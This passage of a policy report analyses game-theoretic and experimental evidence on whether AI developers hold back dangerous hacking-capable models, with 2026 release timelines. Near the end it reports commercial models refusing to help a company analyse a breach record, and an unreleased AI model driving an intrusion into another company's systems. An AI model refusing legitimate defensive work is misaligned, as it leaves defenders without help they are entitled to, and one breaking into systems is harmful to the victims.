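Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the curse directly in *It Only Takes One*, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges, and AI researchers. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would further it.

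Participants often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, and participants imposed events too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

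In *Unilateralist*, Baldava describes and simulates one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player receives a private signal pointing to one of the boxes and is told the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the signal is right. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on B. The table shows how confident a player should be before insisting on B and the average confidence that players did require, according to Baldava's approximations of the data from Lewis and colleagues.

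| Players | Best threshold | Average threshold, prize of 1 cent | Average threshold, prize of 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 83% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 76% | 80% |

Players in groups of three were about as cautious as they should have been, or slightly too cautious when the prize was larger. But players hardly raised their thresholds as the group grew. The averages also understate the problem, because individual thresholds varied widely and a single player with a low one can impose box B on everybody. If developers behave similarly, they may be cautious enough when two or three of them have a dangerous capability but fail to become more careful when ten do.

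People do sometimes reason about when their choice matters. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six vote as a jury would. When conviction required unanimity, many participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. This roughly matches the theory, since a vote to convict matters only if everyone else votes to convict too, which is itself evidence of guilt.

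The experiments show that the curse can occur among informed people with a common goal, including AI researchers, but they are weaker evidence about companies. The scenarios have no shareholders, competitors or internal review, and a prize of 1 dollar is a low stake. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues which found that firms in federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse, suggesting that organisations can learn the necessary caution. But a firm that overpays at auction bears the loss itself and sees it in its accounts, whereas most of the harm from a misjudged release falls on other people, and the developer may never learn how much it caused.

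## Whether all developers will hold back: theory and experiments

Joint restraint can fail even if every developer judges the danger correctly. A developer may gain more from a release than it loses from its own share of the harm. Or it may be willing to hold back but doubt that the others will.

### Three payoff patterns

The three games below again involve two developers, A and B, who can each publish a model that writes exploits. The first publication does 3 units of harm to each of them, and a second adds none. Only the publisher's gain differs between the games. In the assurance game, either developer gains 2 by publishing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 4 if it publishes alone but only 2 if both publish, because they then compete for the same users. In the free-driver game, B gains 4 whenever it publishes, and A gains 2 whenever it does. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

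| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Free-driver game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A publishes | −1, −3 | 1, −3 | −1, −3 |
| Only B publishes | −3, −1 | −3, 1 | −3, 1 |
| Both publish | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In the assurance game, the two-developer game introduced at the start, each player prefers to hold back only if the other does too. If A thinks B will publish with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is −3*q* from withholding and −1 from publishing, so withholding is better as long as *q* is below 1/3. With more developers, A has to be confident that all the others will withhold. If there are five and A thinks the other four decide independently, A should withhold only if each has less than about a 10% chance of publishing. With ten developers, the limit falls to about 4%. Developers who would all prefer that nobody publish can therefore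 still publish because they fear that someone else will.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and get −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Trust does not help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gains by publishing.

This pattern arises only if the developers gain partly at each other's expense. If each gained 4 no matter how many published, both would publish and end up with 1 without regretting it, but the software users would be worse off.

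In the free-driver game, B publishes regardless of what A does. A then publishes too, because its payoff is −1 if it publishes and −3 if it holds back. Reassuring B would not change this, because B does not publish out of fear of A. Reassurance can get both players to hold back only in the assurance game, while the other two games require a change in someone's payoffs.

### Racing to build the system

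Developers also decide how fast to build a model and how much testing to skip, and in these decisions one developer's gain clearly comes at the others' expense. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

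A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. But the team also makes its system more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The two effects balance at

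s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by making its own victory more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At *e* = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster. A low μ means skipping precautions matters more than capability.

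| What each team knows | μ = 1, 2 teams | μ = 1, 5 teams | μ = 4, 2 teams | μ = 4, 5 teams | μ = 10, 2 teams | μ = 10, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters most and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind, and the runner-up tends to be closer when there are more teams.

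Lower enmity (*e*) greatly reduces the risk. With μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, halving *e* reduces the risk from 50% to zero for two teams, but only from 80% to 60% for five.

AI developers are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since outside testers publish scores for each new model, although undisclosed internal models leave some doubt about who leads. The theoretical model assumes a single winner, whose system is the only one that can cause a disaster. In practice, the developer in second place can still do great harm by publishing an AI model that writes exploits, so extra developers may add danger even where the table shows them reducing it.

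In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked which of the payoff patterns such a race has. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most economically or militarily relevant tasks. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Being first is worth W, and being second is worth L. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

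A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*). If that is more than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the race is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let W = 10, L = 2 and *x* = 0.2. Each country gets 6 if neither accelerates, and a country that accelerates alone gains another 2.4 before counting the harm. If *c* = 1, accelerating alone yields 7.4, so both accelerate and each ends up with 5. If *c* = 3, accelerating alone yields only 5.4, so mutual restraint is stable.

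In this model, one accelerating country is enough to cause all of the harm. A country whose rival has accelerated will therefore suffer the harm whatever it does, so it does best to accelerate too, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were riskier than one.

They also let the race run over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Restraint can then survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. In the example with *c* = 1, assuming both speeds have equal payoffs until AGI arrives, a country that breaks the truce gains 2.4 only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can respond. It loses 1 for certain, because the race is dangerous from then on. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, the expected gain is only 0.24, less than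 the loss. If the chance is above 42%, the truce collapses. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems near, and it always depends on each side noticing quickly that the other has accelerated.

### Which pattern fits AI developers

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and different decisions probably have different patterns. In the race to build more capable systems, much depends on how valuable a short lead is. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about half a year or less, so a laggard can soon do much of what the leader can. If a lead brings only that temporary advantage, W − L is small and the race is an assurance game. A company or government that expects a few months' lead to bring lasting dominance sees a prisoner's dilemma instead. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides perceive the stakes alike, but restraint ends for both if even one side sees a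 dilemma.

The decision to publish weights looks more like a free-driver game, because companies that sell hosted access benefit from withholding their weights, while developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot gain users and prestige by releasing theirs. If so, persuading the closed companies to promise restraint would achieve little.

But even the developers most willing to publish hold some capability back. Moonshot, for example, filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro and so released less hacking ability than it could have. Each developer seems to prefer some level of openly available capability, and the one that prefers the highest level can impose it on the rest.

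### When the lowest effort counts

Economists have tested assurance games extensively in the laboratory, mostly using weakest-link games. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed Hirshleifer's ranking of the three aggregation rules in games where players moved in turn. When players chose simultaneously, by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt note that the support for Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links came from two-player games.

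Larger groups behaved very differently in the experiments of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played for up to ten rounds without talking. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 and then learned the lowest choice in the group. A player's earnings in dollars were

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

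Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when another chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when the others chose 7, so the players had no conflict of interest.

The players still failed to coordinate on the highest effort, 7. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of them had moved to an effort of 1 by the tenth round. The experimenters then made effort free, which removed the risk of choosing 7, and 84% immediately chose 7. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to 1 within five rounds. The players evidently understood the game but feared that others would choose low effort.

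Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. Among players who kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Those whose partner changed every round showed no clear trend.

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber collected the results of several studies that used versions of this game. The table shows the groups' results in the fifth round.

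| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Someone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Coordination is already unreliable with three players and very unlikely with six. The payoffs explain much of this. A player choosing between 7 and 1 should expect to gain from the higher effort only if the chance that everybody else chooses 7 is above 50%. A single partner therefore only has to be more likely than not to choose 7, but if 15 others decide independently, each must choose 7 with a probability of more than 95%.

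The players in these games knew what full effort was, but developers seldom know how much caution is enough. The experiments in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* tested the effect of such uncertainty. Students in Vienna played in groups of ten, each with 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Everyone in a group lost €15 if the group missed its target. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to contribute the target amount, and under the summation rule, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount. The target was either 15 tokens per person or a random number between 10 and 20 that nobody knew in advance. Each group played once without communicating, and then the experimenters reshuffled the groups and let members announce non-binding pledges. The table shows the average chance of reaching the target.

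| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known target | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, uncertain target | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known target | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, uncertain target | 37% | 50% |

Average contributions under the weakest-link rule were about the same whether or not the target was known, but groups failed because of a few low contributors. With pledges and an uncertain target, only 5% of players contributed nothing, but 40% of the groups were certain to fail because at least one member had given fewer than 10 tokens. Even a small range of uncertainty, between 14 and 16 tokens, cut the chance of success from 90% to 46%.

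An average would therefore be a misleading measure of developers' caution.

### When one player wants more than the rest

The idea of a free driver comes from climate policy. Wagner and Weitzman introduced the term in 2012 as a counterpart to the free rider. A country could cool the planet cheaply by reflecting sunlight away, a method called solar geoengineering. Because countries prefer different temperatures, the one that wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone.

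Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the idea with 144 students in Bologna. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team of two students acted as one player, whose ideal for the group's total production was 2, 6 or 10 units. Each unit a player produced cost that player 4, and each unit of difference between the group's total and a player's ideal cost that player 10. Players with an ideal of 10 therefore had good reason to keep producing until the total reached 10, even if they paid for all of it.

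In groups of six, with two players preferring each ideal total, the best total for the group was 6, but the average was 9.8. Players who wanted 10 made 86% of the effort and earned about 65% more than those who wanted 2. The group earned 82% of what it could have.

The size of the group hardly affected the outcome as long as players could only add to the total. A player with an ideal of 10 produced 8.4 units on average against one opponent. In groups of six, the two players with that ideal produced 4.2 each, or 8.4 together. The outcome in this game depends on the highest ideal, so a new player makes it worse only if their ideal is higher than everyone else's.

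In other sessions, players could also produce negative units to cancel what others had done. In theory, this would bring the total down to the ideal 6 but waste much effort. The average total was 5.97, but the total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases. It was zero or less in about 23% of cases and 15 or more in about 16%. Groups earned 34% of the possible amount, compared with a predicted 67%. Even the players who wanted 2, who should have valued a way to resist, earned 33 on average, compared with 70 in the sessions without negative units.

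Here groups of six did much worse than pairs. Swings above and below the best total cost 8% of possible earnings with two players and 44% with six. The total fell outside the range of the players' ideals in 26% of two-player cases and 52% of six-player cases. Inexperience cannot explain the difference, because the same students had played ten rounds in pairs before they joined the larger groups. With six players, each must guess what five others will add or cancel, and one player's wrong guess throws off everyone else's response.

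Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the test with 192 students in Wyoming. They used groups of three, with ideals of 2, 6 and 10, and reshuffled the groups after each of the 20 rounds. Players decided alone and could not communicate. Cherry and colleagues added a best-shot version, in which the largest individual production set the level for the group.

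| | Summation | Best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Level the group experienced | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Produced by the player who wanted 10 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Produced by the player who wanted 6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Produced by the player who wanted 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Under both rules, the level was far above the best total of 6. Under summation, the would-be free driver left about a third of the total to the others. Under best shot, it provided nearly all of the level, and the others paid for about 6 units that had almost no effect. Releases of model weights are closer to the best-shot version.

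Counter-measures again brought the average close to 6, but they destroyed so much value that groups earned only 25% to 50% of the possible amount. Players still fought less than theory predicted. When everyone had equal funds, they produced or cancelled about 19 units in total, against a predicted 36. As equal endowments rose from 100 to 200, the average level rose from 3.6 to 7.8, although theory predicted no change. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues found that paying the free driver to do less had only a modest effect, especially in larger groups.

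The results on counter-measures apply only partly to AI. If a developer publishes a model that finds software flaws, other developers can help defenders repair them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This resembles cancelling units because one side spends resources to undo the other's work, and the two efforts can escalate. But removing too many flaws from a program harms nobody, so the swings below the ideal level, which caused much of the damage in the six-player games, have no obvious counterpart in software repair. They might have one in politics, if governments responded to a release with restrictions broad enough to block harmless models too.

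### Students and companies

Most of these players were students who earned a few dollars or euros, while AI developers are large companies with lawyers, public commitments and years of dealings with one another. Some of these differences make joint restraint easier than in the laboratory.

Frontier safety policies are a kind of pledge, and in the Vienna experiment pledges tripled the success rate under the weakest-link rule when players knew the target. But developers' situation is closer to the version with an uncertain target, where pledges raised the success rate only to 15%. People also don't always keep pledges. In a 2014 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, cited in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, participants contributed about half of what they had promised. Lawyers can turn promises into contracts, but they may also warn that an agreement between competitors to withhold products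 could violate competition law.

Repeated dealings help less than one might expect. The groups of 14 to 16 also kept the same members in every round, and they still fell to the lowest effort. A player in a weakest-link game can punish a careless member only by lowering its own effort, which hurts the whole group. Similarly, once one developer has published a dangerous model, a rival gains no leverage by publishing an equivalent one. The rival could threaten to publish a model at the next level of capability, but it would suffer some of the resulting harm itself.

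Groups in the laboratory experiments could also recover from a bad round, because each round started afresh. Published model weights remain available, so developers cannot treat an early failure to hold back as practice for another try at the same level of capability.

The findings on group size are harder to apply to AI developers. A dozen or fewer developers are near the frontier, and for a new capability the number may briefly be two or three. The experiments suggest that restraint has its best chance while the number is that small, if the developers want it. Weber's table has no groups of four or five, so it can't show exactly where between three and six coordination becomes unlikely. He also points out that many large firms and communities do coordinate, even though large groups in experiments almost never do. These firms and communities have usually grown from small ones, and newcomers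 know what the existing members expect. A new AI developer can read its rivals' policies, but it has no obligation to adopt them and may have entered the market to offer what they withhold.

Companies may also free-drive more readily than individuals. The free drivers in Abatayo and colleagues' six-player games were teams, and they made 86% of the total effort. Cherry and colleagues' free drivers were individuals and made 64%, which is further from what purely self-interested players would do. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in other ways, including whether groups stayed together. Abatayo and colleagues chose teams partly because earlier research generally found them more rational than individuals. Internal review may catch errors in a company's reasoning, but if the company gains from a release that harms others, more careful reasoning would make the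 release more likely.

The most important difference between these experiments and AI development is who bears the losses. In all of the experiments, the players bore the losses from every failure, and together they would have gained by avoiding it. When a developer publishes a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on software users and other outsiders. Even if developers trusted one another completely and coordinated on the outcome that suits them best, they could still release more than the public would choose.

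## "Someone else will release it": rivals, substitutes and delay

A developer that expects a competitor to publish a similar model may decide that its own restraint is pointless. In the free-driver game that is correct, because once B has published, A only loses users by holding back. But developers usually make the argument before anyone has published, and then it rests on four premises:

1. Another developer will release a model with the same capability, on terms that are at least as permissive.
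2. People who want to do harm will find that model an adequate substitute.
3. It will arrive so soon that the delay is worth little.
4. The other developer will release it whatever this one does.

If all four are true, withholding a model prevents very little harm, but that does not show that releasing it does any good. A competitor's model that will soon be as useful to criminals will soon be as useful to security teams too, so it would replace the public benefits of an early release as well as the harms. It would not replace the users and prestige that the first developer would gain, which is a reason for caution when a developer uses this argument to justify its own release.

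### What one developer's restraint buys

Suppose N developers could each publish the capability, and each waits a random time that averages M months. Suppose also that a developer's chance of publishing in the next month is the same however long it has already waited, which makes the waiting times exponential. The first release then comes after M/N months on average. If one developer abstains for good, it comes after M/(N − 1) months. The abstention therefore buys

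delay = M/(N − 1) − M/N = M/(N(N − 1))

With M = 24 months, the averages are as follows.

| Developers | First release if all are willing | First release if one abstains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 4.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 0.3 months |

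For six developers, the average delay of 0.8 months combines two outcomes. Five times out of six, another developer would have published first anyway, so abstaining changes nothing. One time in six, the abstaining developer would have been first, and its restraint delays the release by 4.8 months on average. A developer that has finished its model while its competitors are still training theirs would almost certainly be first, so it should expect its restraint to delay the release by something like 4.8 months. The argument that "someone else will release it" is therefore least convincing when the leader makes it.

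Developers also differ in how eager they are to publish. Suppose one would publish after 3 months on average, and each of five others after 60 months. The first release would then come after 2.4 months on average. That would rise to 12 months if the eager developer abstained, but only to 2.5 months if one of the others abstained instead.

Criminals and governments can also get a capability without any release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats theft, leaks, distillation and competitors' releases as separate routes whose rates add up. If six developers each have M = 24 months and thieves would obtain one of the models after 12 months on average, one developer's restraint delays access by about 0.4 months, compared with 0.8 months without theft.

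### Marginal risk and self-fulfilling forecasts

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing substitutes. According to Commey, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open models before releasing it.

Marginal risk works badly as a measure if developers count unreleased models as already available. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test, and developers A and B each have a model that scores 80. A expects B to publish and concludes that its own release adds nothing. B reasons the same way about A. Both publish, and the best open score rises by 20 points, though each developer calculated a marginal risk of zero. More accurately, A's release adds 20 points for as long as B would otherwise have taken to publish.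 If B would have published three months later whatever A did, A is responsible for three months of extra danger.

The baseline also only rises. Once a model that scores 80 is public, a developer can say that releasing a model that scores 84 adds 4 points, although the same release would have added 24 a month earlier.

As in the assurance game, a forecast that others will publish may be correct only because each of them expects the rest to publish too. To test the fourth premise, a developer should therefore ask what its competitors would do if they were sure it would hold back.

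With six developers and M = 24 months, one developer's public commitment delays the first release by 0.8 months if the other five don't react. If the commitment leads them to wait 20% longer, the delay grows to 1.8 months. But if they see a gap in the market and wait 20% less, the first release comes about five days earlier than it would have without the commitment.

### Clauses about competitors in safety frameworks

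Several developers have written a version of this argument into their frontier safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

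Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar passage in 2025. It said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would do this on the grounds that it added little to the danger, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Meta's framework from the same month included substitutes in the threshold itself, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since then.

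OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has acted, so two developers cannot trigger it merely by expecting each other to act. Anthropic's 2025 wording left more room for that because it also covered a competitor that was about to cross a threshold.

All of these clauses follow weakest-link logic, which often doesn't hold for hosted products. If few people seeking to misuse a model would switch providers, a careful provider that lowers its safeguards lets in many who would otherwise have given up. OpenAI would then have difficulty meeting its own condition about overall risk.

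### Who finds a substitute first

Withholding a model delays some people more than others. An intelligence agency can try to steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains an open-source library usually cannot. Commey models this with two rates. Sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at rate λ_S per year and ordinary defenders at rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Restriction gives the adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D.

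Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At a rate of λ, the chance of finding a substitute within a year is 1 − e^(−λ), and a release raises it to 100%. A third group, opportunistic attackers, lacks the skill or money to look for substitutes.

| | Has a substitute after a year without a release | Added by a release |
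|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | close to 100 points |

With these rates, a release gives defenders more new access than it gives sophisticated adversaries, but it gives opportunistic attackers the most. "Someone else will release it" may therefore describe an intelligence agency's options more accurately than a teenager's. If instead λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, a release gives sophisticated adversaries 3.7 times as much new access as it gives defenders.

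Commey extends the model from access to welfare by adding the benefits of openness, the harm from opportunistic misuse and a one-time penalty for the loss of control. Commey then compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The table shows how often each policy was best under the main input ranges and under wider ones.

| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
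| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled hosted access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares count how many combinations of assumptions favour each policy, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, only 7.7% of combinations favoured controlled access. The 43.6% mostly reflects Commey's choice of ranges, which makes it weak support for open release.

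Controlled access did best in 25.3% of cases when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest, so replaceability weakens the case for restriction. But the amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest. A developer that has shown only that sophisticated adversaries will get the capability anyway has not accounted for opportunistic misusers, who affect the result more.

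Commey's model also treats the waiting times of adversaries and defenders as independent. A competitor's open release breaks this assumption because it reaches both on the same day. If both sides get substitutes mainly through such releases, restriction favours adversaries only when they can steal or distil a model earlier, or put a published one to use faster.

Commey's example of restrictions delaying a defender is the breach that Hugging Face investigated in July 2026. The company used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, because commercial models had refused to work with records that contained real attack commands. The intruder was itself a model, and withholding it from the public had not prevented it from breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver of the intrusion was one of its unreleased research models,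 which was running with reduced safeguards during tests of its hacking ability.

### Whether a head start works

A developer can try to delay adversaries without delaying defenders by giving selected defenders early access. The head start succeeds only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, if defenders deploy at rate μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

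P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In Commey's main example, defenders need about 5 months on average (μ = 2.5). The last row of the table comes from another of Commey's examples, in which defenders are slow and adversaries are fast.

| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No time limit |
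|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 6 months | 38% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Extending the window past a certain length achieves little, and from then on only faster repair or slower substitution improves the odds. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date.

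*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) supports early access more strongly. It notes that safety frameworks govern whether a company deploys a model but give little guidance on when each group should get it. In the paper's game, a laboratory chooses how long defenders will have a new model before adversaries do. A defender and an adversary then race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch.

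Each round of the game lasts a week, and each step succeeds with a probability that depends on which model that side has. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results. For a single flaw, and leaving aside exploits built from patches, the estimates imply these average times:

| Defender's model | Adversary's model | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after |
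|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both become faster, but the adversary's lead grows from about one week to three. The defender comes out ahead only if it has the better model to itself. Working backwards from a patch is also a practical threat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that had been published but not yet shipped.

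Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of Landolt and colleagues' simulations, depending on which pair of successive models they examined. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The best length is much less certain than the finding that early access helps. It was only 12 weeks when the game had one flaw instead of two, and it depends on an assumed penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues could not estimate from data.

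Their game also has only one laboratory, so the adversary stays a generation behind until the window ends. Suppose instead that a competitor publishes an equivalent model after an exponentially distributed wait averaging six months. A 168-day window would then run its full length only 40% of the time, and defenders would have the model to themselves for about 110 days on average.

Much of the disagreement with Commey comes from what each model includes. Landolt and colleagues leave out opportunistic misuse and the wider benefits of open release, and they treat all defenders as a single player that gets the AI model at once. Commey includes defenders who are not selected for early access. Competitors appear in Commey's model only as part of a fixed rate, so neither model can show whether a developer's restraint changes what its competitors do.

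### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model to repair their own systems and widely used open-source software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security work. One participant, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, which Landolt and colleagues put at about ten times the number found with Opus 4.6.

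Anthropic also expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to developers that did not intend to deploy them safely. It concluded that defenders had to hurry, whereas in the replaceability argument the same forecast is a reason to release.

The table shows when later models appeared.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April | under 24 | Hosted |
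| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | about 9 June | 63 | Hosted |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July | 111 | Open weights |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | about 28 August | 143 | Open weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November | 211 | Open weights |

OpenAI had a comparable model almost at once. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two models may have been less evenly matched than some early comparisons suggested. Epoch AI found that several benchmarks had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, and that Glasswing participants received a much stronger one. In any case, OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, so criminals still had no unmonitored copy of such a model. The first premise was therefore false in April, even though a competitor had caught up.

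Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to the public on about 9 June, long before the 168 days in Landolt and colleagues' calculation had passed. In their game, a public release gives adversaries the model's full ability. But Anthropic hosted Fable 5 with safeguards, and could tighten them or withdraw the model, so adversaries probably gained less from it.

The open models of early summer were not adequate substitutes either. In June, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 was better, but it scored 32% on the British and American institutes' exploit test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

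GLM-5.3 was the first open model with a serious claim to match Mythos Preview. Lambert wrote that it had crossed the same threshold "by all measures". Epoch AI's index is harder to interpret. Barry places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. That means January or February, before Mythos Preview was public, if we count back from the release of the weights, but March or April if we count back from the estimate's publication in mid-October.

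The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June that is newer than Mythos Preview, on three simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Open models therefore seem to have reached the level of Mythos Preview between 143 and 211 days after Anthropic announced that model.

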